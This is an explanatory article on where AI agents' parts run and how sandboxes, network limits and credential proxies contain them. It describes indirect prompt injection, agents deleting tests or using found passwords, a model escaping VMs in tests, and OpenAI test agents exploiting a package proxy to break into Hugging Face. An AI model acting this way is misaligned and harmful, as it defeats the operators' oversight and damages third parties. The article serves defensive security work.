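# Hosting AI agents in the cloud, at the edge or on premises: isolation, shared infrastructure, data location and monitoring

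## What are the parts of an AI agent, and where can each one run?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. People use agents to write and test programs, answer customers, search company records or operate equipment. An agent can change files, send messages or spend money before anyone has looked at its output, unlike a chatbot, which returns text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it.

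The usual places to run an AI agent are a provider's data centre (cloud hosting), the device where the agent acts (edge hosting) and the user organisation's own servers (on-premises hosting). The choice affects how well anyone can contain the agent, who else shares the hardware, whose laws apply to the data, and who can monitor the agent and stop it. In its security guidance, OpenAI advises businesses to consider where an agent is hosted as well as what it can access. Most products run in more than one place because an agent has several parts, which often run on different machines with different owners.

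### One turn of the loop

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a program that fails one of its automated tests. The program reads dates, and it rejects 29 February.

The request goes to the harness, the program that runs the loop. The harness assembles one long text and sends it to the model. The text contains standing instructions from the agent's maker, a list of the tools the model may call (read a file, edit a file, run a command), the developer's request, and a record of everything that has happened so far, which is empty at the start.

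The model replies with text that includes a request, in a fixed format, to run the failing test. It has to make a request because it cannot open the developer's files or execute commands itself. The harness checks the request against any rules the developer or the company has set, and some harnesses also ask a person for approval. The harness then passes the command to the sandbox, the restricted environment in which the agent's commands and code run. The test fails there and prints an error message with a line number. The harness adds that message to the record, which completes one turn.

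On the next turn, the harness sends the whole record again, including the error message, because the model stores nothing between calls. The model returns a request to read the file that contains the faulty line. On the following turn it requests a change to that line, and then another run of the test. When the test passes, the model writes a short summary instead of requesting another action, and the harness stops.

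Users easily overlook that the agent therefore sends everything it reads to the machine that runs the model. Even if the source code is stored on a developer's laptop, each file the agent reads becomes part of the model's next input, as do error messages, directory listings and any passwords in them.

### Five parts, often on different machines

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an agent system in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), repeats this definition almost word for word. It replaces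 "AI" with "super intelligence", or SI, but describes the same kind of system. Questions about hosting need a finer division than these two parts, so this section divides an agent into five.

Model inference means running the trained model to produce each reply. Large models need racks of specialised processors, so inference usually happens in a data centre owned by the model's developer or a cloud company. An organisation that wants to run inference itself generally needs an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download.

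The harness, by contrast, is an ordinary program that runs easily on a laptop. It still matters because it usually holds the credentials for the model and the tools, and every action the model requests must pass through it.

The sandbox may be a restricted area on the same laptop, or a container or virtual machine in a data centre. A container shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine, while a virtual machine has its own kernel. Some agents have no sandbox, so their commands run with all the rights of the person who started the agent.

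An agent's data and memory include the files, databases and mailboxes it works on, the record of its turns, and any notes it keeps from one task to the next. A single task can use source code on a laptop, customer records in an online service and a conversation history on the model vendor's servers.

The monitor is the software or person that watches the agent and can interrupt it. The three agencies recommend monitoring at the level of the model, the harness, the host machine and the network, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a commentary by lawyers. Whoever runs each of these parts has first access to what can be observed there. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga says that when a vendor hosts its own agent, the vendor usually has the agent's trajectory, the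 step-by-step record of what it did, and the customer has the audit logs of the systems the agent accessed.

### Cloud, edge and on-premises

The three kinds of hosting differ in who controls the hardware and where it is located. In cloud hosting, a provider controls the machines, which are in its data centres and usually serve other customers (tenants) too. In on-premises hosting, the organisation that uses the agent owns or controls the servers, whether they are in its own building or in rented space.

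Edge hosting puts the agent on or near the device where it acts, such as a laptop, a phone, a vehicle or a factory gateway (a small computer that connects factory machines to a network). The term "edge" refers to location, and who controls the device varies. Owners control their phones, an employer's IT department normally manages a work laptop, and a manufacturer may update a car's software for as long as the car runs.

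Some arrangements fall between these kinds. For example, a cloud provider may install and manage racks in a customer's building, so the hardware is on the customer's premises but the provider keeps much of the control. An on-premises system can also be connected to outside networks. Only an air-gapped system has no such connection, so an agent that calls a model in someone else's data centre cannot be air-gapped.

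Product descriptions tend to use the terms "local agent" or "cloud agent", which often describe where only one part runs. The table shows three common arrangements.

| Part | Laptop agent that calls a cloud model | Agent that its vendor hosts | Agent on company servers with an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model inference | Vendor's data centre | Vendor's data centre | Company servers |
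| Harness | Laptop | Vendor's data centre | Company servers |
| Sandbox | Laptop, if there is one | Vendor's data centre | Company servers |
| Data and memory | Laptop, though whatever the model reads also goes to the vendor | Vendor's data centre and any services the customer connects | Company servers |
| Monitor | Vendor sees the model's text; the laptop's owner can watch the commands | Vendor sees the agent's steps; customer sees its own systems' logs | The company, if it builds one |

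In the first arrangement, the model runs in the cloud, which also holds a copy of everything the model has read, at least while the model processes it. People often call this arrangement local because the program opens on the laptop and edits files there.

An agent's parts can also move with little change to what the user sees. *The Agentic Perimeter is Distributed*, a blog post by the security company Evoke Security, says that the early harnesses for Claude Code and the Cowork desktop app ran on the user's own machine and called a model at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Evoke Security reports that in July 2026 Anthropic changed Cowork to run entirely on Anthropic's infrastructure by default. Users could still start it from the desktop, but the harness and the sandbox had moved from the edge to the cloud, which changed whose machine a misbehaving agent would damage.

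An organisation can also choose to run the parts in different places, for instance by keeping the data and the sandbox on its own servers and renting the model.

### Four threats

Whether a hosting choice is safe depends on the danger in view. Four dangers matter here, and they call for different protections.

An outsider can hijack an agent through the text it reads. Suppose the agent in the earlier example consults the documentation of a public code library, where an attacker has added a sentence instructing AI agents to upload the developer's access keys to a given address. That sentence and the developer's request both enter the model's input as text, and the model may follow the wrong one. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and NIST lists it among the risks specific to agents, together with poisoned training data and planted backdoors. Hosting has little effect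 on whether the model follows the injected instruction, but the location of the sandbox determines what a hijacked agent can reach. On a laptop, that could be files and signed-in accounts; on a company's premises, the internal network; and in a cloud sandbox, only what someone has placed there or connected to it.

An agent can also exceed its instructions with no attacker involved. Told to make a test pass, it might delete the test, or find a password on the disk and use it to change a system that nobody mentioned. NIST's request includes this under the risk from "uncompromised models", and gives the example of specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the wording of a goal but defeats its purpose. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA named such an event an "SI control incident" and limited the term to significant actions that neither the operator nor any adversary directed. National Law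 Review explains that an action resulting from a prompt injection counts as instructed, so it falls outside the definition.

Evidence for unprompted overreach comes largely from the companies that build the models. The TechRadar article counts roughly 30 accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026 of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or evaluation. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. With other documented cases included, the article's total exceeds 80. Both counts come from one person at a firm that sells security services, and they concern tests more than everyday use. People were also partly at fault. The article reports that, in Anthropic's case, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left test machines connected to the live internet while the models had been told they were in an offline simulation.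 The three agencies nevertheless advise operators to assume that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". For this threat, the hosting of the sandbox and the monitor matters most because it determines how strong the barrier is and who can see the agent cross it.

Customers of a cloud service share processors, storage and management software, and a flaw in any of these may let one customer read or disrupt another's work. A company that uses its own servers and devices avoids sharing them with outside customers, though departments that share a server can still interfere with each other.

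The last threat is the operator of the infrastructure, or a government with power over the operator. Whoever administers a machine can ordinarily read the data it stores and processes, and a court or security service may order the administrator to hand that data over. On-premises hosting removes the outside provider, but the state in which the organisation operates may still order the organisation itself to hand over data.

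### What NIST asked about hosting, and what commenters answered

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI systems, asked the industry about hosting in a request for information published on 8 January 2026. It invited developers, users and security researchers to comment by 9 March. The request covered only agents whose actions make lasting changes outside the agent itself. It excluded ordinary chatbots and the misuse of agents for cyberattacks.

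NIST's question 1(b) asks how threats vary with several factors, among them "hosting context (including components on premises, in the cloud, or at the edge)". The word "components" fits the way agents are built, since parts of one agent can run in different places. But 1(b) was not among the nine questions NIST named for respondents short of time. Question 2(b), on how the effectiveness of defences varies, lists nearly the same factors but omits hosting. NIST also set aside the risks that agents share with other software to concentrate on those that arise from the model. Threats from other tenants and prying operators are old problems of shared computing, so half of the threats that depend most on hosting were near the limit of what NIST was asking about.

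Several of the priority questions relate to hosting, though they don't use the word. NIST asked how to constrain an agent's access to its environment, how to undo unwanted actions, and how to monitor the places where agents act, including the legal and privacy obstacles to that monitoring.

NIST's request for information on security considerations received over 500 responses, according to a slide presentation from its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE, 2026). *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), published in May as NIST AI 800-5, reports wide agreement among commenters that agents bring novel security threats and that security concerns hold back adoption. Commenters also widely held that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. They wanted practical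 guidance, help with sharing information, and standards from government. These are the views of people and companies who chose to respond, and the abstract that summarizes them does not distinguish between cloud, edge and on-premises hosting.

Many respondents have a direct interest in the outcome. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents the response from Perplexity, which says its agents serve millions of users and thousands of enterprises. Anthropic also responded, favouring common terminology, better measurement and open standards that would not leave control with a few gatekeepers. Such companies know how agents behave in use, and they would also have to follow any resulting rules.

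*Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a summary by the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, reports that the most common position in the filings was that NIST should extend its existing security frameworks to agents instead of building a new one. Amazon and Microsoft were among those who took this position. Respondents regarded monitoring as essential but immature. The summary also reports that Cognition, a company that makes a coding agent, clearly prefers virtual machines to containers for isolating agents.

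## How do containers and virtual machines contain an agent, and how well do they hold?

The strength of a sandbox depends largely on which kernel handles the agent's requests. To read a disk or open a network connection, a program must make a system call, a numbered request that the kernel carries out. If the sandbox shares the kernel of the host (the machine it runs on), as a container does, a flaw in that kernel can expose everything on the machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and an agent that takes over that kernel still has to break out of the virtual machine to reach the host.

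*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers and assumes that the agent itself is the adversary and has full rights inside the sandbox. This assumption is useful for comparing designs because the barrier has to hold whether a harmful command comes from an injected instruction or from the model's own error.

### One file request through five designs

The coding agent in the earlier example had to read the file with the faulty date check. The command it ran made an "open" system call naming that file. Without a sandbox, the kernel checks only whether the developer's account may read the file, and the account can usually read much more than the project's files.

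A process sandbox, commonly built with Landlock on Linux or Seatbelt on macOS, adds a policy to that check. The policy might allow the agent's command to read files only in the project folder. The host kernel receives the open call, compares the path with the policy and, if the policy allows it, opens the file as it would for any other program. The agent can escape through an exploitable flaw in the host kernel or through a policy that allows too much.

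A container's namespaces give a group of processes their own view of files, other processes and the network, so a path such as /etc/passwd leads to the container's copy instead of the host's. Control groups (cgroups) limit how much memory and processor time the group can use, and a system-call filter rejects calls that the group should not need. A call to open that file passes the filter, since almost every program opens files. The host kernel then finds the file in the container's directory tree and reads it.

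The default filter in Docker, a widely used container system, blocks only 44 of more than 300 system calls, according to *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026), a comparison of five sandbox products. The rest reach the host kernel. To escape, the agent needs a flaw in the host kernel that one of these calls can trigger, a flaw in the program that sets up the container (often runc), or a careless setting, such as write access to a folder that belongs to the host. A kernel bug that affects one container affects every container on the machine, according to *Tracekit Box* (2026), a design for a VM-based agent sandbox.

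gVisor, which Google develops, puts a substitute kernel in between. This substitute, the Sentry, is an ordinary program on the host that carries out system calls on the agent's behalf. When the agent's command calls open, gVisor intercepts the call and the Sentry handles it, turning to the host kernel only for what it cannot do itself. In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's test, a filter restricted the Sentry to 84 system calls. An agent would normally have to take control of the Sentry through a flaw in it, and then find a flaw in the host kernel that those 84 calls can trigger.

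In a microVM, the agent has its own complete Linux kernel, called the guest kernel. When the agent opens a file, the guest kernel finds it on the VM's virtual disk and checks permissions. If the contents are not already in the VM's memory, the guest kernel requests the blocks it needs from the virtual disk. The processor then pauses the guest and passes control to the hypervisor. On Linux, the hypervisor consists of KVM, which is part of the host kernel, and a separate program, such as Firecracker, that simulates the disk and other devices. Firecracker, developed by Amazon Web Services (AWS), reads the requested blocks from a host file that stores the whole virtual disk and copies them into the guest's memory. The host kernel never receives a request to open the agent's file by name.

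To escape a microVM, an agent usually has to control the guest kernel first. Many sandboxes make this easy by giving the agent administrator rights inside the microVM. The agent then needs a flaw in the simulated devices or in KVM. A flaw in the devices may still not be enough, because Firecracker runs under its own filter, which allowed 55 system calls in the same test.

Kata Containers applies this design to existing container tools by running each container in a lightweight VM. Software on the host manages the container through a helper program inside the guest, which creates another connection to defend. In *CVE-2026-24834*, Edera, which sells a competing product, describes a Kata flaw from February 2026 with a severity of 9.4 out of 10 and attributes it to misplaced trust in the guest.

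A full VM handles the open call the same way as a microVM but uses a different device program. This program, commonly QEMU, can simulate displays, sound cards, several kinds of disk and network adapters, and older hardware that some operating systems expect. Each simulated device is host code that processes requests from the guest, so each one adds a place where a flaw could let the agent escape.

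### How a virtual machine gets its own memory

A separate kernel would offer little protection if it could read and write the host's memory. The processor prevents this through second-level address translation.

Programs on modern computers use virtual addresses. The kernel maintains page tables that map each virtual address to physical memory, and the processor uses them to translate the address on every access. A guest kernel maintains page tables too, but they map to guest-physical addresses, which are only positions within the memory the VM appears to have. The processor translates these addresses again using a second set of tables, which the hypervisor controls and the guest cannot change. Intel calls this feature Extended Page Tables.

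A program's address *v* leads to the host location *h*(*g*(*v*)), where *g* is the guest's translation and *h* is the hypervisor's. An agent that takes over the guest kernel can change *g* as it likes, but the processor still applies *h* to every result. Suppose the hypervisor assigns pages 9,000 to 9,999 of the host's memory to a VM. The guest kernel can rearrange those thousand pages in any order, but no entry it writes will lead to page 10,000. If the guest uses an address that has no entry in *h*, the processor stops the guest and hands control to the hypervisor.

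This boundary depends on the hypervisor filling in the tables correctly, and it doesn't cover the device program, which runs on the host and must read the guest's memory to collect requests. If the device program mishandles a malformed request, the guest may be able to influence a process that has access outside the VM. The number of simulated devices therefore matters even when the memory tables are correct. The host's operator can also still read the guest's memory unless the processor encrypts it, as in a confidential VM, and data can still leak through processor components that tenants share.

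### What stronger isolation costs

*Nanvix* (2026) presents a new operating system for short cloud jobs and compares start-up times in different environments on one Intel server. The researchers started a very small web server 1,000 times in each environment and timed the interval from the first request to the reply, including network setup. They also measured the reply time once the server was running.

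| Environment | Median first reply | Reply time exceeded in 1 of 100 starts | Median reply once running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | 3 ms | 19 ms | 0.12 ms |
| gVisor | 161 ms | 1,186 ms | 0.39 ms |
| Firecracker, started from scratch | 1,055 ms | 1,098 ms | 0.24 ms |
| Firecracker, started from a snapshot | 69 ms | 84 ms | No separate figure |

Starting a VM from a snapshot, a saved copy of a VM that has already started, removes most of the startup delay. gVisor started faster than a fresh Firecracker VM but responded more slowly afterwards. The comparison did not include an ordinary container, and its workload was much simpler than an agent's, so the figures are better for ranking the designs than for predicting a particular agent's startup time.

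For many agents, these delays are small compared with the wait for the model. *Caging the Agents* (2026), an account of agents in healthcare, reports that each model reply took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds, while gVisor added about 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection. gVisor also slowed sequential file reading by about 20 to 40%, but this mattered little because the agents spent most of their time waiting for the model. The slowdown would matter more for a coding agent that searches thousands of files or compiles a large program.

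Start-up time matters more if every command gets a fresh sandbox. *Sandlock* (2026), which describes a process sandbox for Linux, gives the example of a Python command that runs for 50 milliseconds. Preparing a container or microVM can take more work than running the command itself. The Sandlock sandbox is meant to start in under 10 milliseconds. An operator can avoid repeated start-ups by keeping one VM for the whole task, but then any file or background process left by one command is still there for the next.

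Memory is the larger expense for a cloud provider. Every VM contains its own kernel, and a host normally leaves memory assigned to a VM after the program that needed it has finished. This wastes memory when the VM runs an agent, because an agent's demand changes abruptly. The harness does almost nothing while it waits for the model, and then a tool such as a compiler may need a lot of memory for a few seconds.

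*Tide* (Wu, Liao and Gu, 2026) explains why the usual remedies suit agents poorly. A host can move idle memory to disk, but it cannot tell whether that memory belongs to a waiting harness, which will need it again, or to a finished tool, which won't. The host can also reduce the VM's capacity during the wait, but the next tool may then have too little.

Their system has the guest pass on this information. The harness and each tool use separate regions of memory, made up of whole 2-megabyte blocks. A small program inside the guest notifies the hypervisor when the harness starts waiting for the model, and the host can then move the harness's memory to disk. When a tool finishes, the host discards that tool's region. The VM's nominal capacity stays the same.

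Wu and colleagues replayed recorded runs of six tasks with three harnesses, all in Firecracker. Tide reduced backing memory, the host memory actually allocated to the VM, by 45.3% with OpenCode, 41.0% with OpenClaude and 34.2% with Codex. The runs took 5.1%, 1.1% and 1.9% longer, respectively. Each task and harness had only one recorded run, and the figures leave out memory already in use when the replay began, so a provider should not expect to fit almost twice as many agents on a machine. Tide also adds a channel for the guest to send requests to the hypervisor. Wu and colleagues measured memory and speed but did not evaluate the channel's security.

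Compatibility is harder to quantify. Because gVisor's Sentry reproduces Linux instead of running it, programs that depend on unusual system calls can fail or slow down, and *Sandlock* mentions build tools as an example. *ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rates gVisor's compatibility as high, the same as Docker's. Both can be right because most programs use common calls, but coding agents run build tools often, so these problems may affect them more.

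A VM runs a real Linux kernel and avoids this problem, but makes working with the host more awkward. Respondents to a survey by Prasakis found it cumbersome to share files between their computer and a sandbox. Lu and colleagues also rate VMs low for ease of deployment because VMs require high privileges on the host. A cloud provider or a company with its own servers has those privileges, but a customer who rents part of a machine may not.

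### What the agent platforms use

Platforms that run agents for many customers mostly use microVMs or gVisor. Wu and colleagues, citing Amazon's documentation, report that Bedrock AgentCore gives each agent a microVM. Prasakis says E2B and Vercel Sandbox, which rent out sandboxes for agents, are built on Firecracker, as are AWS Lambda and Fargate. Pillar Security's *your ai agent will run untrusted code now what* lists gVisor for Modal and Kata combined with gVisor for Northflank. Agent Sandbox, which runs on the cluster-management system Kubernetes, lets the operator choose between gVisor and Kata.

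Most of these descriptions come from outsiders, and the arrangements can change. For example, Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested a version of Daytona that used containers, while Prasakis lists both containers and microVMs and notes that Daytona's code has not been public since June 2026.

On laptops, sandboxes that share the host kernel are more common. Prasakis puts the built-in sandboxes of Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and Grok Build in this group. Docker Sandboxes and several open-source projects offer microVMs on Macs, but users have to install them separately. Moving an agent from a laptop to a cloud service therefore often changes the type of isolation.

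### Are virtual machines safer than containers?

The case for VMs is strongest when the flaw is in the kernel that containers share. In May 2026 a researcher disclosed Dirty Frag, a group of Linux flaws that let a user with an ordinary account gain full administrator (root) rights. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-003 Networking subsystem Privilege Escalation* (2026) confirms this and lists the three current major versions of Red Hat's Linux as affected.

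*Dirty Frag*, a post by ShivamNayak11 for the sandbox company declaw.ai, compares what the same exploit could do in a Docker container and in a Firecracker microVM. In the container, the exploit gained root privileges and read protected information about the host. In the microVM, it took over the guest kernel but could not reach the host, even though the tester had given it more initial privileges and left the guest kernel unpatched.

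The company sells Firecracker sandboxes, and Red Hat's bulletin confirms the flaw but not the comparison. The container test also showed only access to host information, not full control of the host. Still, the result is what one would expect from the two designs. The container relied on a single kernel for isolation, and the exploit defeated it. The exploit also worked in the microVM, but the agent remained confined to the memory assigned to the guest.

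Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted about 3,500 published Linux kernel vulnerabilities in the 24 months to 20 May 2026. Most would not help an agent escape, but an agent in a container can reach far more of the kernel's code than one in gVisor or a microVM. The isolation software had only 11 published flaws in the same period. The table shows how these were distributed and gives two other findings about the five products studied.

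| Product and design | Published flaws in the isolation software | Flaws that could allow an escape | Filter between the isolation software and the host kernel | Age of the isolation software in the default installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daytona, container (runc) | 4 | 4 | None | Current |
| gVisor, user-space kernel | 3 | 0 | 84 calls allowed | Current |
| E2B on the customer's servers, microVM (Firecracker) | 2 | 2 | 55 calls allowed | Unchanged for 399 days |
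| Arrakis, microVM (Cloud Hypervisor) | 2 | 1 | On 32 of 33 threads | Unchanged for at least 471 days |
| microsandbox, microVM (libkrun) | 0 | 0 | None | Updated every one to three months |

The products differ in ways that don't follow from their designs. Daytona turned off Docker's default system-call filter, which other container products keep. microsandbox also had no filter on its device program, so an agent that broke into that program would face fewer obstacles than in Firecracker. Two of the three microVM products ran old isolation software that lacked fixes for serious flaws, while the container product was up to date.

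These flaw counts are only a rough guide to security. For two of the three microVM flaws that could allow an escape, the advisories described a possible route to the host, but nobody had published a complete attack. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no published flaws in libkrun, but they also found no public testing programme for it, so the zero may only mean that few people have looked. Totals also differ between studies. Lu and colleagues count one published flaw in user-space kernels over ten years, while Andronchik and Lokhmakov list seven in gVisor alone.

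A customer choosing between a microVM and gVisor has to weigh the microVM's stronger barrier against gVisor's greater public evidence of testing. gVisor undergoes continuous fuzzing, a common way to find flaws by feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs, and the results are public. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no such programme for any of the three microVM engines, although AWS probably tests Firecracker privately.

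A barrier's protection also depends on the skill of whoever is trying to cross it. In the same May post, ShivamNayak11 pointed out that Google offered $250,000 for an escape from a KVM guest and that only one such escape had ever been publicly demonstrated. That record came mainly from human attempts. In a March 2026 benchmark by the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, models escaped from containers with known weaknesses but failed at the harder kernel-level tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Breaking out*.

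In *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, the security firm Trail of Bits counted three escapes from an ordinary VM by August by a model with advanced hacking skills, although the firm says the first attempt crashed the host instead of getting out. The model also crashed the host from inside Firecracker but did not escape in the time allowed.

Trail of Bits recommends virtualization software with a small attack surface, such as Firecracker, and a Linux distribution that delivers updates quickly. Turning off devices that an agent doesn't need, such as a display, removes code that it could attack. The firm also advises operators to limit an agent's network access, credentials and running time, monitor it, and start each task in a clean environment. A time limit makes sense because a capable agent can keep trying to escape for hours, and a clean environment removes anything it left behind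 inside the sandbox.

The claim that VMs are safer than containers is well founded when the threat is a flaw in a shared kernel. It is weaker when the VM has many simulated devices, and weaker still if nobody updates the host. A current gVisor installation may be a better choice than a microVM whose device program is more than a year old, though no test has compared the two directly.

### Who patches the host?

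After developers release a fix, a Linux distribution or sandbox product has to adopt it, and whoever runs the machine has to install it, often with a restart that interrupts the agents. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the developers of runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor almost always disclosed a flaw and released its fix on the same day. gVisor's developers had often released the fix months before they announced the flaw. The long delays came after the fixes were released, when products kept using old versions.

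A flaw found in Firecracker in April 2026 shows how much isolation depends on the host's maintainer. Anthropic reported it to AWS, which patched it quickly, and no AWS services were affected, according to Edera's *Minimal Is No Longer Enough*. Edera competes with Firecracker, so it had little reason to favor AWS, but it doesn't say how many days the patch took. When Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked the version of E2B that customers install on their own servers, its default configuration had gone at least 44 days without the fix. They could not determine which version E2B's own cloud service used, because E2B does not publish it.

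A cloud provider can be the fastest to patch, since it controls the whole fleet and, in AWS's case, writes the hypervisor. The customer has to trust the provider's word that the patch has been applied. The provider patches only the part it manages, so a customer who rents a VM and runs several agents in containers inside it has to update the kernel those containers share.

On a company's own server, the delay in patching depends on both the Linux distribution and the company's staff. On 8 May, the day after the Dirty Frag disclosure, Linuxiac's *After Copy Fail, Linux Now Faces Dirty Frag Privilege Flaw* reported that Debian had a fix only in its development version. AlmaLinux was testing patched kernels, and Ubuntu had published guidance on reducing the risk but no fix. Red Hat still marked its response as ongoing on 21 May. By then researchers had disclosed a variant that needed further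 kernel fixes, according to the University of Cologne's *Vulnerabilities CVE-2026-43284 ("Dirty Frag")* (2026), so administrators who had patched promptly had to patch again.

Two servers running the same version of Ubuntu could also differ in how well they contain an agent, depending on where the administrator obtained Docker. Ubuntu declined to fix three runc flaws from November 2025 in one of its standard packages because it considered the change too intrusive, while Docker's own packages included the fixes.

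Unlike a cloud customer, a company that runs its own hosts can change them before a fix arrives. For example, Red Hat published instructions for disabling the network features affected by Dirty Frag. An administrator could apply them the same day, though doing so would break some encrypted connections between sites.

Laptops are the least documented case, since none of these studies measures how long kernel or hypervisor fixes take to reach them. The delay presumably varies with the operating system, the employer's rules and how willing the owner is to restart. The ordinary VM in the Trail of Bits test ran on the tester's development machine, with an older Debian release that he preferred for its stability. He concluded that such a release receives fixes too slowly to contain a capable agent. That is only one machine, but a developer's laptop could easily have the same problem.

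Linux containers need a Linux kernel, so on a Mac, tools such as Docker Desktop run them inside a Linux VM, which partly protects the Mac. An agent that exploited a Linux kernel flaw from a container would gain control of the VM, but it would need another flaw to reach macOS or files the user hadn't shared with the VM. On a Linux laptop, a container normally shares the laptop's own kernel, so the same exploit could give the agent control of the laptop.

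Many developers run coding agents without a sandbox. Prasakis surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used coding agents, and fewer than 40% of those users ran the agents in a sandbox. He recruited respondents through his professional network, a start-up community in Zurich and his university, and regards the result as anecdotal. If it is close to typical, an agent on a laptop usually runs with its owner's full rights, and the owner has not yet faced the choice between a container and a VM.

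## What can an agent still reach from inside a sound sandbox?

A kernel or hypervisor boundary limits what an agent can do to the machine it runs on, but not what it can do with the network connections and credentials the operator gives it. A coding agent hijacked by an injected instruction can upload the developer's access keys over an ordinary internet connection without escaping the virtual machine.

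Tuttle (2026) argues in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* that operators should treat network access as part of the sandbox. Tuttle writes for Vercel, which benefits from this argument because it sells sandboxes with a built-in firewall. But incidents at OpenAI and flaws in Amazon's and Docker's products support the argument.

### Limiting where the agent can connect

Egress control restricts the traffic that leaves the sandbox. The strictest setting blocks all network access, which suits an agent that analyses a file already in its sandbox. But a coding agent usually has to download software or save its results elsewhere.

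A sandbox may be connected to the internet even when its operator believes it is offline. In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) reported that Irregular, a company that tests its models, had mistakenly left supposedly offline test machines connected to the internet, as in the Anthropic case. The exercise had a fictional target whose name happened to match a real domain, and a model broke into the real website. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) records a similar problem in sandbox-runtime, Anthropic's tool for restricting what commands can reach. The tool did not properly enforce its network limits if the operator had listed no permitted domains, although most people would expect an empty list to block everything. Anthropic has fixed the bug. An operator can catch mistakes like these by trying to connect to an outside address from the sandbox before the agent starts.

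Most operators need something less strict, usually an allowlist, which blocks every destination not on it. Vercel's firewall runs on the host, outside the microVM, so even an agent that controls the guest kernel can't switch it off. When a program in the sandbox opens an encrypted connection, it first sends the site's name unencrypted. The firewall checks that name against the list and also checks the IP address. If both are acceptable, it allows the connection without decrypting it.

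The firewall can therefore detect that the agent has connected to GitHub, but not whether it is downloading a library or uploading a password to a stranger's project. An inspecting proxy can distinguish the two. For destinations the operator selects, it decrypts each request, checks what the request would do, and re-encrypts it before sending it on. The operator could then allow downloads from one project and refuse all uploads. Because the proxy can read everything in those requests, the operator has to protect it carefully.

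An allowlist also has to cover name lookup. Before connecting to a website, a program looks up the site's numerical address through a Domain Name System (DNS) server. That server may forward the query to one run by the domain's owner. A program can hide data in the names it looks up, and the owner can hide instructions in the replies.

The security company BeyondTrust demonstrated this in Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter, a service that runs code for agents, according to The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026). The service's optional "sandbox" mode blocked network access but still allowed DNS queries. VPN Central's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration* reports that AWS deployed a fix in November 2025, then withdrew it, decided the behaviour was intentional and changed its documentation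 instead. AWS advises customers who need complete isolation to run the service in a private network whose rules they control and to filter DNS queries there.

Docker's microVM product, Docker Sandboxes, had a similar gap. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), its allowlist covered web traffic, but its DNS server forwarded queries for any name. The strictest setting in Vercel's sandbox blocks all network traffic, including DNS. The operator has to select that setting, since the default is unrestricted internet access, according to Vercel's documentation.

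Some products let the operator change the network rules during a task. Cloudflare (2026), for example, documents how to replace a running sandbox's network policy without restarting it. An operator might open the network while the agent installs libraries, close it before the agent runs code it has written, and then allow one destination for the result. This is easiest when the steps are predictable, because a coding agent that discovers a missing library halfway through will need the network again.

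### Keeping credentials away from the agent

An agent that uses a company's database or a paid online service needs a credential. The simplest way to provide one is to store a key in a file or setting inside the sandbox. Every program in the sandbox can then read the key, and anyone who gets a copy can use it from another computer until someone cancels it.

Short-lived tokens reduce the damage from theft because a stolen copy soon stops working. But an agent can do a lot in an hour, and the source that issued the first token will often issue another, so a token's permissions matter at least as much as its lifetime. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, for example, one agent obtained temporary credentials for a server. The credentials let it read information about that server and the job running on it, but the system refused its requests for wider listings and stored secrets.

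Another method keeps the key in a proxy outside the sandbox. The agent's program sends a request without the key, and the proxy checks the destination, adds the key and forwards the request over an encrypted connection. A hijacked agent can't leak the key because the key never enters the sandbox, but it can still use the key through the proxy. If the key allows deleting records, the agent can send a request to delete them. Tuttle therefore recommends keys with narrow permissions, and Vercel's proxy can restrict a key to particular operations at one address.

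A proxy that holds API keys outside the sandbox can still leak them. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* describes a flaw in Docker Sandboxes that Docker patched on 30 November 2026. The product kept keys in a proxy on the host, but a change to a third-party agent kit, an add-on that configures the agent, could make the proxy send them to destinations the developer had not approved, without any escape from the microVM. Thirteen integrations shared the faulty code, including those for OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. A researcher at Endor Labs demonstrated the flaw with a test key, and PCQuest found no confirmation of widespread attacks.

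### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing reached the internet through a service they had permission to use, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was ExploitGym, 898 tasks that require an agent to find and exploit software weaknesses. Most of these agents used an internal research model, and others used GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability.

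The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software packages through Artifactory, which downloads packages from public registries and keeps copies for later use. OpenAI ran Artifactory on its own systems partly for security, according to its technical report of 26 August, so that the test containers would contact one internal service instead of many public ones. Artifactory still needed internet access to fetch packages, and the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in it to make it send requests to the internet on their behalf.

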